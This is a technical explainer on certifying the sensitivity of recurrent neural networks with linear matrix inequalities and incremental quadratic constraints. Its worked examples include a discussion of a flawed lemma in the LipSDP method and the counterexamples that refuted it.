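# Certifying the robustness of recurrent models with linear matrix inequalities and incremental quadratic constraints

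## What does it mean to bound a recurrent model's sensitivity?

A recurrent model has an internal state, which it updates at each time step from the previous state and the current input. Recurrent neural networks are the best-known kind. Engineers train them on recorded data to simulate physical systems. For example, in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) trained networks to predict the water levels in three connected tanks from the flow into each. The state stores information about how full the tanks already are. It also makes errors hard to contain, because a disturbance at one step can stay in the state and alter every later output.

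Certifying robustness means proving an upper limit on how much a change in the input can change the output. The methods come from robust control, the branch of control engineering that deals with systems whose parts are known only roughly. They reduce the proof to checking a property of one matrix.

### The incremental gain

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, write a recurrent model in state-space form,

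$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad y_t = g(x_t, u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the input at time $t$, $x_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output, each a list of numbers. Once somebody fixes the initial state $x_0 = a$, the two equations turn any input sequence into one output sequence. The size of a sequence up to time $T$ is its ℓ2 norm,

$$\|u\|_T = \sqrt{\sum_{t=0}^{T} |u_t|^2},$$

with $|u_t|$ the ordinary Euclidean length. The sequence 3, 0, 4 has norm 5. A change of 0.1 at a single step and a change of 0.01 at each of a hundred steps have the same norm, so the measure treats a short jolt and a long faint hum as equally large.

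Now take two runs of the same model. One starts from state $a$, receives the input $u$ and produces the output $y$; the other starts from $b$, receives $\tilde u$ and produces $\tilde y$. The model has an incremental gain bound of $\gamma$ if, for every such pair and every $T$,

$$\|y - \tilde y\|_T^2 \le \gamma^2 \|u - \tilde u\|_T^2 + d(a,b).$$

The term $d(a,b)$ accounts for the different initial states. When $a = b$, it is zero and the inequality becomes $\|y - \tilde y\|_T \le \gamma \|u - \tilde u\|_T$, so $\gamma$ is also called a Lipschitz bound, meaning a limit on how much a function stretches distances. Any number larger than a valid $\gamma$ is also valid, so the smallest one is of most interest.

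For example, let the state be a single number, with $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t$ and $y_t = x_t$. Adding 0.01 to the input at every step gradually raises the output by nearly 0.1, about ten times the input change. No input change is amplified by more than a factor of ten in the ℓ2 norm, so the incremental gain is exactly 10. The term $d(a,b) = 10(a-b)^2$ is enough to account for any difference between the initial states $a$ and $b$.

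The formula of Revay and colleagues has a term for errors in the initial state, and their proof yields an explicit expression for it, but anyone who quotes $\gamma$ alone leaves the term out. Hamelbeck and Schiffer's complaint that the framework does not account for these errors is therefore only partly fair. Hamelbeck and Schiffer treat the initial state as an additional input and bound the change in the last output relative to the combined change in the initial state and the input sequence. On average over 100 trained networks, the sensitivity measured this way was highest for very short sequences and levelled off after roughly ten steps. The early peak matters in model predictive control because the controller repeatedly restarts its model, so the influence of the initial state never has time to fade.

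### Why compare any two runs?

The classical way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a nonnegative function of the state that decreases along each run, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Engineers construct it around a known solution, usually a state of rest. Revay and colleagues consider this inappropriate for a learned model, whose purpose is to simulate responses to new inputs. Each new input produces a new solution that nobody knows in advance.

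The objection does not apply to linear models. If $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, the difference between two runs with the same input obeys $\Delta_{t+1} = A\Delta_t$, which is also the equation of the model with no input. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021) point out in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* that stability of the rest state therefore carries over to every pair of runs, but that this does not hold for nonlinear models.

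A single neuron can show the failure. Let $x_{t+1} = \tanh(3x_t + u_t)$ and $y_t = x_t$, where tanh is a common activation function that maps every number into the interval from −1 to 1. With zero input, the neuron has stable rest states near 0.995 and −0.995, and a local Lyapunov analysis succeeds around either one. If the neuron instead starts at zero and receives an input of 0.001 at the first step and zero afterwards, its output climbs to about 0.995 within ten steps. An initial input of −0.001 sends it to about −0.995. The two input sequences differ by 0.002 in norm, but after a hundred steps the output sequences differ by about 19, over nine thousand times as much. This ratio keeps growing with the length of the run, so no finite $\gamma$ exists, even though the output stays bounded. Manchester and colleagues describe a worse case in which networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) activations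 have bounded but chaotic runs, so that neighbouring runs separate rapidly.

Limiting the size of the output relative to the input does not bound sensitivity either, because it does not compare one run with another. The ordinary gain, as defined in *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability* (2024), limits the size of the output to a multiple of the size of the input, plus a constant. The memoryless function $y = u\sin(u^2)$ has an ordinary gain of at most 1, because its output is never larger than its input. Yet its slope is about 126 near $u = 7.93$ and takes arbitrarily large values further out. According to *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis* (2021), the control theorist George Zames introduced the incremental gain because he noticed that the amplification of a nonlinear system generally depends on the input. Even input-to-state stability, a widely used refinement in which the size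 of the input limits the size of the state, allows runs that are extremely sensitive to perturbations, as *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) notes.

### Contraction, and what it leaves open

A model is contracting if any two runs under the same input converge exponentially:

$$|x_t - \tilde x_t| \le K\alpha^t |x_0 - \tilde x_0|.$$

Here $x_t$ and $\tilde x_t$ are the states of the two runs at time $t$, and the constants $K > 0$ and $0 \le \alpha < 1$ are the same for all initial states and inputs. With $K = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a difference in the initial state shrinks by a factor of about a thousand in ten steps. Contraction rules out both chaos and a pair of stable rest states like the tanh neuron's. It suits learned models because users rarely know the true initial state.

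Forgetting the initial state is closely tied to having a finite incremental gain. *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability* cites a result that, for an operator derived from a dynamical system, a finite incremental gain is equivalent to asymptotic stability of every trajectory, provided that inputs can steer the state and outputs reveal it. A finite gain can still be very large. The model $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 1000u_t$ with $y_t = x_t$ halves any difference in the initial state at each step, but its incremental gain is 2000, so a sustained input change of 0.001 eventually moves the output by almost 2. Slow forgetting can also make the gain large. In $x_{t+1} = 0.999x_t + u_t$, the input has weight 1, but the effects of past inputs accumulate and the gain is 1000. Revay and colleagues therefore distinguish a guarantee that the gain is finite but of unknown size from a guarantee that it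 is at most a prescribed $\gamma$, since only the second gives a numerical bound on sensitivity.

### Attack searches and certificates

For a nonlinear network nobody can simply read off the smallest valid $\gamma$. One approach is to search for a bad case. Revay and colleagues approximately solve

$$\hat\gamma = \max_{u \ne v} \frac{\|S(u) - S(v)\|}{\|u - v\|},$$

where $S$ is the trained model as a map from input to output sequences, by gradient ascent: they adjust the two inputs step by step in the direction that raises the ratio. The resulting observed sensitivity is a lower bound. The pair of inputs proves that the model can amplify a change by at least $\hat\gamma$, and leaves open whether a different pair would do more damage.

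A certificate proves an upper bound $\gamma$ on the model's sensitivity that holds for every pair of inputs, though $\gamma$ may be larger than the true value. Finding the exact value is impractical in general, because computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for networks without recurrence, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for all networks. One can still bound the true value from below and above.

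The tank experiments show how much the choice of search matters. Hamelbeck and Schiffer estimated the sensitivity of their networks from ten million random input pairs, and separately by gradient ascent from five random starting points. Random sampling always gave the lower estimate, and the gap widened as the sequences grew longer, because the worst inputs occupy a tiny part of a space that expands with every time step. Random sampling alone would have made the networks look safer than they are. The certified upper bound was less than 1% above the gradient-ascent estimate for sequences of length 1 and roughly 30% above it for long ones. Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute the 30% gap to looseness in the certificate, not to a weak search. That is plausible, but the two figures show only that the conservatism, the gap between a proved bound and the true worst case, is between zero and roughly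 30%.

### Why not multiply the bounds of the single steps?

A much simpler way to get an upper bound is to bound each step separately. Suppose one step multiplies a difference in the state by at most $L$ and adds at most $M$ times the difference in the input. A change in the input at the first step then produces a state difference at most $L^{N}M$ times as large $N$ steps later. If $L$ is below 1, the factors for all steps add up to at most $M/(1-L)$, which is a useful bound. If $L = 1.1$, the factor $L^N$ is about 14,000 after a hundred steps and has more than forty digits after a thousand.

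Sometimes such numbers are true. In an unstable model small perturbations really can grow at each pass, and no bound holds for all sequence lengths. The trouble is that the product explodes for many harmless models as well. Take a matrix that Manchester and colleagues use as an example of a stable one,

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_{t+1} = A\Delta_t.$$

One application of $A$ can stretch a vector by a factor of 2.06, so multiplying the step bounds over a hundred steps gives a bound above $10^{31}$. In fact, every application after the first halves the difference, which after a hundred steps is below $10^{-29}$ of its original size. The step-by-step bound is off by sixty orders of magnitude because it assumes that the difference lies in the direction that $A$ stretches most at every step, whereas $A$ immediately turns each vector out of that direction.

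One could require $L < 1$ during training, as Hamelbeck and Schiffer did for their tank networks by penalizing recurrent weight matrices that can stretch a vector. This requirement excludes $A$ and every other stable model that briefly stretches some vectors before shrinking them.

### The matrix tools

The remedy is to replace the squared length $|\Delta|^2 = \Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2$ with a weighted version, such as $V(\Delta) = \Delta_1^2 + 6\Delta_2^2$ for the matrix above. The vector $(0, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0)$ after one step, so its length doubles, but $V$ drops from 6 to 4. If $V$ drops for every nonzero vector, no difference can grow beyond $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$ times its initial length, however long the run.

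Checking every vector one at a time is impossible, and here positive definite matrices come in. A symmetric matrix $Q$ is positive definite, written $Q \succ 0$, if $z^\top Q z > 0$ for every nonzero vector $z$; it is positive semidefinite, $Q \succeq 0$, if the value is never negative. For a 2-by-2 matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} a & b \\ b & c \end{bmatrix}$$

positive definiteness amounts to $a > 0$ and $ac > b^2$. With $a = c = 2$ and $b = 1$ the matrix passes. With $a = c = 1$ and $b = 2$ it fails, and the vector $(1, -1)$ shows why, since it gives $1 - 4 + 1 = -2$. Two arithmetic checks thus settle infinitely many inequalities.

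Write the yardstick as $V(\Delta) = \Delta^\top P \Delta$ with $P$ diagonal, its entries 1 and an unknown $p$. Then $V$ decreases along every run exactly when

$$P - A^\top P A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.75 & -1 \\ -1 & p - 4 \end{bmatrix} \succ 0,$$

that is, when $0.75(p-4) > 1$, or $p > 5.33$. The choice $p = 6$ works; ordinary length, $p = 1$, does not. The condition on $p$ is a linear matrix inequality (LMI): the unknown enters the matrix only through multiples and sums, and the matrix has to be positive definite or semidefinite. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1993), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, observed that a wide variety of control problems take this form and that computers can solve them very efficiently. The reason is convexity. If two choices of the unknowns satisfy an LMI, so does their average, and a solver cannot get stuck in a local optimum.

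Many useful conditions contain squares or inverses and do not look like LMIs. The Schur complement often converts them. For a matrix in blocks,

$$\begin{bmatrix} Q & S \\ S^\top & R \end{bmatrix} \succ 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad Q \succ 0 \ \text{ and } \ R - S^\top Q^{-1} S \succ 0.$$

In the 2-by-2 case with $Q = 1$, $S = x$ and $R = y$, the right-hand side is $y > x^2$. This condition is quadratic in $x$, but it can be written as an LMI in $x$ and $y$ by using a larger matrix.

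A semidefinite program minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. The gain of the earlier model $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t$ is the solution of one: minimise $g$ subject to

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.19p - 1 & -0.9p \\ -0.9p & g - p \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

where $g$ stands for $\gamma^2$ and $p$ weights the squared difference between the two states. By the Schur complement, $g$ must be at least $p + 0.81p^2/(0.19p - 1)$, with $p$ above 5.26. The minimum lies at $p = 10$ and equals 100, which gives $\gamma = 10$ once more. For a neural network the matrix is larger, and the activation functions enter through a quadratic inequality that follows from limits on their slope. Since that inequality describes them only roughly, the optimum is in general an upper bound on the gain and no longer the gain itself.

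### Origins

The input–output view of stability grew out of work on feedback amplifiers at Bell Laboratories from 1927 on. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *Input–Output Stability*, credit its extension to nonlinear systems in the late 1950s and early 1960s chiefly to Zames, Irwin Sandberg and V. M. Popov. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, looked for conditions under which a feedback system is both bounded and continuous. Continuity concerns differences between runs. Sepulchre, Chaffey and Forni (2022), in *On the incremental form of dissipativity*, recount that such incremental analysis lost ground to the study of single equilibria in the 1980s and 1990s, until Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine revived it with contraction analysis in 1998. Control theorists had meanwhile become interested in neural networks.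 Suykens and Vandewalle (1995), in *Global asymptotic stability criteria for multilayer recurrent neural networks*, derived sufficient conditions for stability. Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1997), in *NLq theory*, built such conditions into training, after an example in which a model trained on noisy data from a stable system could develop unwanted oscillations. Manchester and colleagues date the first method for learning contracting nonlinear models to 2010. In 2019, Miller and Hardt published a stable class of recurrent neural networks in which the stability proof is fixed and only the weights are trained. Revay and colleagues made the joint search for weights and proof convex in 2020, and Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, found a way to train without any explicit constraint.

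## How can an activation function be replaced by a quadratic constraint?

We could compute the exact gain of the model $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t$ because the difference between two runs of a linear model obeys a linear equation. This is not generally true of a neural network because its activation functions are nonlinear. Each neuron takes an input $v$, applies an activation function $\phi$ and outputs $w = \phi(v)$. The activation function is a fixed scalar function such as tanh or ReLU, which returns $v$ if $v$ is positive and zero otherwise. Everything between the neurons is linear, apart from constant biases.

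Robust control replaces $\phi$ with one quadratic inequality that $\phi$ satisfies, discarding most of what else is known about it. The proof then covers everything that satisfies the inequality. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that any property that holds for this larger family also holds for the original network. However, the family may contain members that behave worse than the original network.

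### From a slope limit to an inequality

Feed two inputs $v^a$ and $v^b$ to the same neuron and write $\Delta v = v^a - v^b$ and $\Delta w = w^a - w^b$ for the differences. The function $\phi$ is slope-restricted to $[0, \beta]$ if, for any two different inputs,

$$0 \le \frac{\Delta w}{\Delta v} \le \beta.$$

The quotient is the slope of the line through two points on the graph of $\phi$. The lower limit means that $\phi$ never decreases, and the upper limit means that two outputs differ by at most $\beta$ times the difference between their inputs.

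Call the quotient $s$. Since $s$ and $\beta - s$ are both nonnegative, so is their product $s(\beta - s)$. Multiplying by $(\Delta v)^2$ removes the fraction:

$$\Delta w\,(\beta\,\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0.$$

Doubled and written with a matrix, as Revay and colleagues use it for recurrent models, this becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} \Delta v \\ \Delta w \end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} 0 & \beta \\ \beta & -2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \Delta v \\ \Delta w \end{bmatrix} \ge 0.$$

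This inequality is an incremental quadratic constraint, meaning a quadratic inequality that holds for the differences between any two inputs of a function and between the corresponding outputs. Fazlyab and colleagues take the definition from a 2011 paper by Behçet Açıkmeşe and Martin Corless on observers, which are algorithms that reconstruct a system's state from measurements. For a single function, the inequality is equivalent to the slope restriction. The product $s(\beta - s)$ is negative for every $s$ outside $[0, \beta]$, so a function that satisfies the inequality for all pairs of inputs must be slope-restricted.

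Here are some values for $\beta = 1$:

| Function | Input moves | $\Delta v$ | $\Delta w$ | $\Delta v\,\Delta w - (\Delta w)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | from −1 to 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU | from 1 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU | from −3 to −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| tanh | from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.182 |
| tanh | from 2 to 3 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| $2v$ | from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| cosine | from 0 to 1 | 1 | −0.460 | −0.671 |

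For ReLU, the quadratic expression in the constraint equals zero whenever both inputs lie on the same side of the origin, because the slope there is 0 or 1. The function $2v$ violates the constraint because its slope is greater than 1, and the cosine violates it because it decreases on some intervals.

ReLU and tanh both have $\beta = 1$. For the sigmoid, *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives the tight value $\beta = 1/4$, whereas Fazlyab and colleagues list $\beta = 1$. The larger value is also valid, but it allows slopes up to four times the sigmoid's maximum.

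For slopes in a general interval $[\alpha, \beta]$, the same argument gives $(\Delta w - \alpha\Delta v)(\beta\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0$. The cosine has slopes between −1 and 1, so it satisfies $(\Delta v)^2 - (\Delta w)^2 \ge 0$. *Simultaneous state and exogenous input estimation for nonlinear systems* (Chakrabarty, Buzzard and colleagues, 2016) includes this example and also $v|v|$. That function never decreases, so it satisfies $\Delta v\,\Delta w \ge 0$, but it gets arbitrarily steep, so it has no finite $\beta$.

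Analysts sometimes use only the fact that ReLU and tanh do not stretch differences, which places their slopes in the interval $[-1, 1]$. Both functions are also non-decreasing, which narrows the interval to $[0, 1]$ and can decide whether a proof is possible. In the model $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t - \phi(1.2x_t)$, each step multiplies the difference between two runs by $0.5 - 1.2s$, where $s$ is the slope of $\phi$ between their two inputs. With $s$ between 0 and 1, the factor lies between −0.7 and 0.5, and the runs converge. With $s = -1$ it would be 1.7, so contraction cannot be proved from the interval $[-1, 1]$ alone. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, criticise recent stability conditions for ignoring that activations are non-decreasing, and show that continuous-time models with non-decreasing activations admit the largest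 set of weights.

### Adding up the neurons

A network with $q$ neurons supplies $q$ such inequalities. To combine them, multiply the one for neuron $i$ by a number $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and add:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{q} \lambda_i\,\Delta w_i\,(\beta\,\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \ge 0.$$

Collect the $\lambda_i$ on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$, with zeros everywhere else, and let $\Delta v$ and $\Delta w$ now stand for the lists of all the neurons' differences. Twice the sum is then

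$$\begin{bmatrix} \Delta v \\ \Delta w \end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} 0 & \beta\Lambda \\ \beta\Lambda & -2\Lambda \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \Delta v \\ \Delta w \end{bmatrix} \ge 0.$$

For $\beta = 1$, Manchester and colleagues write the same condition as $(\Delta v - \Delta w)^\top \Lambda\,\Delta w \ge 0$, where the matrix $\Lambda$ is the multiplier. If the input to one ReLU neuron moves from −1 to 2 and the input to another moves from −1 to 1, the products $(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i)\,\Delta w_i$ are 2 and 1. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 5$, their weighted sum is 7.

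The multipliers matter because a single sum is weaker than the separate inequalities. Suppose neuron 2 has $\Delta v = 1$ and $\Delta w = 2$, which is impossible for a slope-restricted function with $\beta = 1$. It contributes −2 to the sum. If both multipliers are 1 and the other neuron contributes 2, the sum is zero and the impossible combination satisfies the constraint. Raising $\lambda_2$ to 5 makes the sum −8, which excludes the combination. The semidefinite program treats the multipliers as unknowns, alongside the weights that measure the difference between two states, and the solver searches for values that exclude the most damaging of these impossible combinations.

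Even with the best multipliers, the constraint retains little information about the network's nonlinear part. It does not capture the activation function's shape, since ReLU, tanh, the identity and the zero function all satisfy it with $\beta = 1$. It also ignores where the two inputs lie. Tanh is almost flat near $v = 3$, but the constraint still allows a slope of 1 there. Biases have no effect, because a constant added to both inputs cancels in $\Delta v$. The constraint also does not require all neurons to apply the same function, or a neuron to apply the same function at every time step.

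Replacing the activation function with this constraint can make the sensitivity bound loose. Suppose two neurons receive the same input $u$ and the output is $y = \phi(u) - \phi(u)$. The output is always zero, so the true sensitivity is zero. But the constraint allows $\Delta w_1 = \Delta u$ and $\Delta w_2 = 0$ at the same time, so the best bound provable with a diagonal $\Lambda$ is 1.

A bound of 1 is the smallest that the matrix inequality could correctly give, because biases do not appear in the inequality and its bound must therefore hold for any choice of them. The network $y = \tanh(u + b) - \tanh(u - b)$ has the same weights, and its slope at $u = b$ approaches −1 as $b$ grows.

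### One point or two

Classical tests for the stability of a rest state often use a related but different condition, the sector condition

$$w\,(\beta v - w) \ge 0.$$

The sector condition compares a single point of the graph with the origin and requires the graph to lie between the horizontal axis and the line of slope $\beta$ through the origin. It does not limit the function's slope between those lines. For example, $\phi(v) = v\sin^2 v$ has a ratio $w/v$ that always lies between 0 and 1. Its output is about 1.57 at $v = \pi/2$ and zero at $v = \pi$. Both points satisfy the sector condition with $\beta = 1$, but their differences are $\Delta v = 1.57$ and $\Delta w = -1.57$, which make the incremental expression about −4.9, so the pair violates the incremental constraint. The slopes of this function grow without limit further from the origin.

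The incremental constraint does imply the sector condition if $\phi(0) = 0$, because setting one of the two inputs to zero turns the first into the second. The sigmoid shows why $\phi(0) = 0$ is necessary. It equals 0.5 at zero, but this offset cancels in the difference of two outputs, so the sigmoid satisfies the incremental constraint. It fails the sector condition at $v = -1$, where $w \approx 0.27$ has the opposite sign to $v$.

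A sector condition can therefore support a proof that the output stays bounded, but not a bound on sensitivity.

### Constraints on a whole system

An activation function has no memory, so its constraint holds at every time step separately. A recurrent model may respond to an input change long after the change is over, and a condition on it has to look at the running total. Revay and colleagues, in their work on recurrent equilibrium networks, use the general form

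$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \left(\Delta y_t^\top Q\,\Delta y_t + 2\,\Delta u_t^\top S\,\Delta y_t + \Delta u_t^\top R\,\Delta u_t\right) \ge -d(a,b) \quad \text{for all } T.$$

Here $\Delta u_t$ and $\Delta y_t$ are the differences in input and output between two runs that start from the states $a$ and $b$. The matrix $Q$ is negative semidefinite, and $d(a,b)$ has the same role as in the definition of the incremental gain. Control theorists call this inequality an incremental integral quadratic constraint, although in discrete time the "integral" is a sum. The matrices $Q$, $S$ and $R$ determine which property the inequality expresses.

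With $Q = -\tfrac{1}{\gamma}I$, $S = 0$ and $R = \gamma I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, each term equals $\gamma|\Delta u_t|^2 - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}|\Delta y_t|^2$. Multiplying the sum by $\gamma$ gives back the incremental gain bound, with $\gamma\,d(a,b)$ as the allowance for the initial states. In the model $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t$ with $y_t = x_t$ and $\gamma = 10$, if the inputs differ by 0.01 at step 0 only, the first term is 0.001. All later terms are negative because the output still differs while the input no longer does, but they add up to only about −0.00005, so the running total never falls below zero.

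The choice $Q = 0$, $S = I$ and $R = -2\nu I$ expresses incremental passivity. For two runs from the same initial state it requires

$$\sum_t \Delta y_t^\top \Delta u_t \ge \nu \sum_t |\Delta u_t|^2, \qquad \nu \ge 0.$$

If the input is a force and the output a velocity, their product is power, and a passive system cannot supply more energy than it has taken in. Roboticists use passivity to keep a machine stable when it touches its surroundings. With $Q = -2\rho I$, $S = I$ and $R = 0$, where $\rho > 0$, the right-hand side becomes $\rho\sum_t|\Delta y_t|^2$. This stricter property implies a gain bound of $1/\rho$, because the sum on the left is at most the product of the norms of $\Delta y$ and $\Delta u$.

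A neuron with slopes in $[0, 1]$ has this last property with $\rho = 1$, since its constraint is $\Delta v\,\Delta w \ge (\Delta w)^2$. It satisfies the inequality term by term and needs no allowance for an initial state. To certify a recurrent model, we use the linear matrix inequality to derive a constraint on the whole system from the constraints on its neurons and the linear equations between them.

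### A lemma that coupled the neurons

Since the diagonal multiplier ignores the fact that all neurons apply the same function, it is tempting to put that fact back. Control theorists had introduced multipliers for repeated nonlinearities around 1999, to analyse stability. Fazlyab and colleagues carried the idea over to sensitivity in LipSDP, a semidefinite program that computes a Lipschitz bound for a trained network without recurrence. Their first lemma states that if neurons $i$ and $j$ share an activation function with slopes in $[0, 1]$, then for any two inputs to the network

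$$(\Delta v_i - \Delta v_j)(\Delta w_i - \Delta w_j) - (\Delta w_i - \Delta w_j)^2 \ge 0.$$

We could then add each such inequality to the sum with its own multiplier $\lambda_{ij} \ge 0$, which would give $\Lambda$ off-diagonal entries.

The corresponding statement is true for single points. The points $(v_1, w_1)$ and $(v_2, w_2)$ of two neurons lie on the same graph, so the line through them has a slope between 0 and 1. If two ReLU neurons have inputs 1 and −3, their outputs are 1 and 0, and $(v_1 - v_2)(w_1 - w_2) - (w_1 - w_2)^2 = 4 - 1 = 3$. If the inputs are 2 and −1, the outputs are 2 and 0, and the expression equals $6 - 4 = 2$.

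Now let the first neuron move from 1 to 2 and the second from −3 to −1. The first has $\Delta v_1 = 1$ and $\Delta w_1 = 1$. The second stays in the flat part of ReLU, so $\Delta v_2 = 2$ and $\Delta w_2 = 0$. The lemma requires a nonnegative value, but

$$(1 - 2)(1 - 0) - (1 - 0)^2 = -2.$$

The faulty step is in the appendix of the LipSDP paper. For a starting point $z$, the proof defines the shifted function $\tilde\phi(z, \delta) = \phi(z + \delta) - \phi(z)$, which gives the change in the output when the input changes by $\delta$. Every shifted function has the same slope limits as $\phi$ and passes through the origin. The proof then applies the result for single points, but that result requires all neurons to share one function, and neurons with different starting points have different shifted functions. With ReLU, for example, raising the input by 1 from a starting point of 1 gives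 the point $(1, 1)$, while raising it by 2 from −3 gives $(2, 0)$. The slope between these points is −1, which is outside ReLU's slope limits of 0 and 1.

If $\phi$ were linear, the shifted functions would all coincide and the coupling would be valid. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) relies on this distinction for pooling layers, which condense several values into one. It allows full multiplier matrices for average pooling, which is linear, but only diagonal ones for maximum pooling.

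Pauli and colleagues appear to have been the first to publish the error. Their main counterexample is a network with one input, one output and two tanh neurons, which simplifies to

$$y = \tanh(u + 1) - \tanh(u - 1) - 0.5$$

and closely follows the cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Both neurons receive the same change $\Delta u$, so $\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2 = 0$ and the lemma reduces to $-(\Delta w_1 - \Delta w_2)^2 \ge 0$. That would force the two neurons' outputs to change by the same amount and the network's output to stay constant. The flawed version of LipSDP accordingly certifies every positive Lipschitz bound for this network, however small. In reality, raising $u$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by about 0.56. Pauli and colleagues put the true Lipschitz constant at roughly 1, by comparison with the cosine; the steepest slope is in fact about 0.93. A diagonal $\Lambda$ yields a bound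 of 1, which is correct and only 7% too high.

They add a pair of ReLU neurons that contradicts the lemma. They print a value of −2, whereas their stated inputs give −3, but only the sign matters to the argument. In *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (October 2020), Revay, Wang and Manchester credit them with the counterexample and trace the failure to the different starting points.

### What remains of LipSDP

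Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of their method. LipSDP-Network, the version that fails, couples every pair of neurons, so its number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer has one per layer. Both use a diagonal multiplier matrix with nonnegative entries, and Pauli and colleagues restate the theorem for exactly these matrices.

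Most of the practical results also still hold, because they used the two sound versions of LipSDP. These results include the comparison with rival methods on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and the timing tests, in which a network with a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons took 735 seconds with one multiplier per neuron and 473 seconds with one per layer. The claim that no longer holds is that full coupling is the most accurate choice, with bounds almost equal to a simple lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant. A number computed from an invalid constraint may lie below the true constant, so a small value is not evidence of accuracy. Full coupling was also impractical, as Fazlyab and colleagues reported that it was intractable even for modestly large networks.

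The correction spread slowly. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) still describes multiplier matrices ranging from diagonal to fully dense, although the corrected theorem covers only the diagonal ones. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) states the theorem with a diagonal matrix and gives the counterexamples as the reason. Revay and colleagues used a diagonal $\Lambda$ in their recurrent models from the start, so the error does not affect their bounds. Other researchers have looked for extra information in the specific shape of ReLU, for example with the copositive multipliers in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023).

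### Coupling across time

In a recurrent model, one could also try to couple a neuron with itself at different time steps. The best-known multipliers for slope-restricted functions do this. They are named after O'Shea, Zames and Falb, who developed them in the 1960s. *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (Heath, Das and Carrasco, 2025) describes them as the widest class known. A Lurye system is a linear system in a feedback loop with a static nonlinearity, and Revay and colleagues write a recurrent network in the same form.

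In the simplest case these multipliers use the inequality

$$\sum_t v_t w_t \ge \sum_t v_{t+1} w_t,$$

which holds for any non-decreasing function with $\phi(0) = 0$ if the inputs eventually return to zero. Reuse the ReLU numbers, this time as two runs of one neuron. The first run has inputs 1 and −3, the second 2 and −1, and both have zeros from then on. Each run satisfies the inequality: the two sides are 1 and −3 in the first run, 4 and −2 in the second. The differences between the runs are $\Delta v = (1, 2)$ and $\Delta w = (1, 0)$, for which the left side is 1 and the right side 2. The inequality fails for the same reason as before, because the neuron starts from a different place at each time step.

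Heath and colleagues credit Kulkarni and Safonov with showing in 2002 that such dynamic multipliers do not in general preserve the incremental property. *Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems* (2025) warns that adding multipliers of this type to tighten a bound may produce invalid certificates.

Richer multipliers remain valid for bounding the size of the output, and Revay and colleagues accept them for that purpose. Heath and colleagues discuss an example from 2004 in which a dynamic multiplier guarantees a finite ordinary gain, yet small changes in the input can change the output considerably. Under a periodic input, this system has at least two different oscillations that attract nearby runs. Heath and colleagues also prove that if the rest of the input settles to a constant value, a suitable multiplier still guarantees that noise of low average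 power causes an output deviation of low average power. This holds provided the proof does not depend on the activation function being odd, that is, on $\phi(-v) = -\phi(v)$. The guarantee is too weak to give a bound that holds between any two input sequences.

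## How does a linear matrix inequality prove a bound on sensitivity?

An incremental quadratic constraint limits how a neuron can change the difference between two inputs within one time step. In a recurrent model, the state carries that difference into the next step, so a bound for the whole model has to follow it over time. If the weights are known and fixed, the proof can track the difference with a single quadratic function, and the only hard part is finding a few numbers that make one matrix positive semidefinite.

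### A linear system in feedback with its neurons

Revay and colleagues separate everything linear in the model from the activation functions:

$$\begin{aligned} x_{t+1} &= A x_t + B_2 u_t + B_1 w_t + b_x,\\ v_t &= C_1 x_t + D_{12} u_t + b_v,\\ y_t &= C_2 x_t + D_{22} u_t + D_{21} w_t + b_y,\\ w_t &= \phi(v_t). \end{aligned}$$

The capital letters are weight matrices and the $b$'s are biases. The first three lines describe a linear system that sends the signals $v_t$ to the neurons. The neurons apply $\phi$ to each entry of $v_t$ and send the result, $w_t$, back to the linear system, forming a feedback loop.

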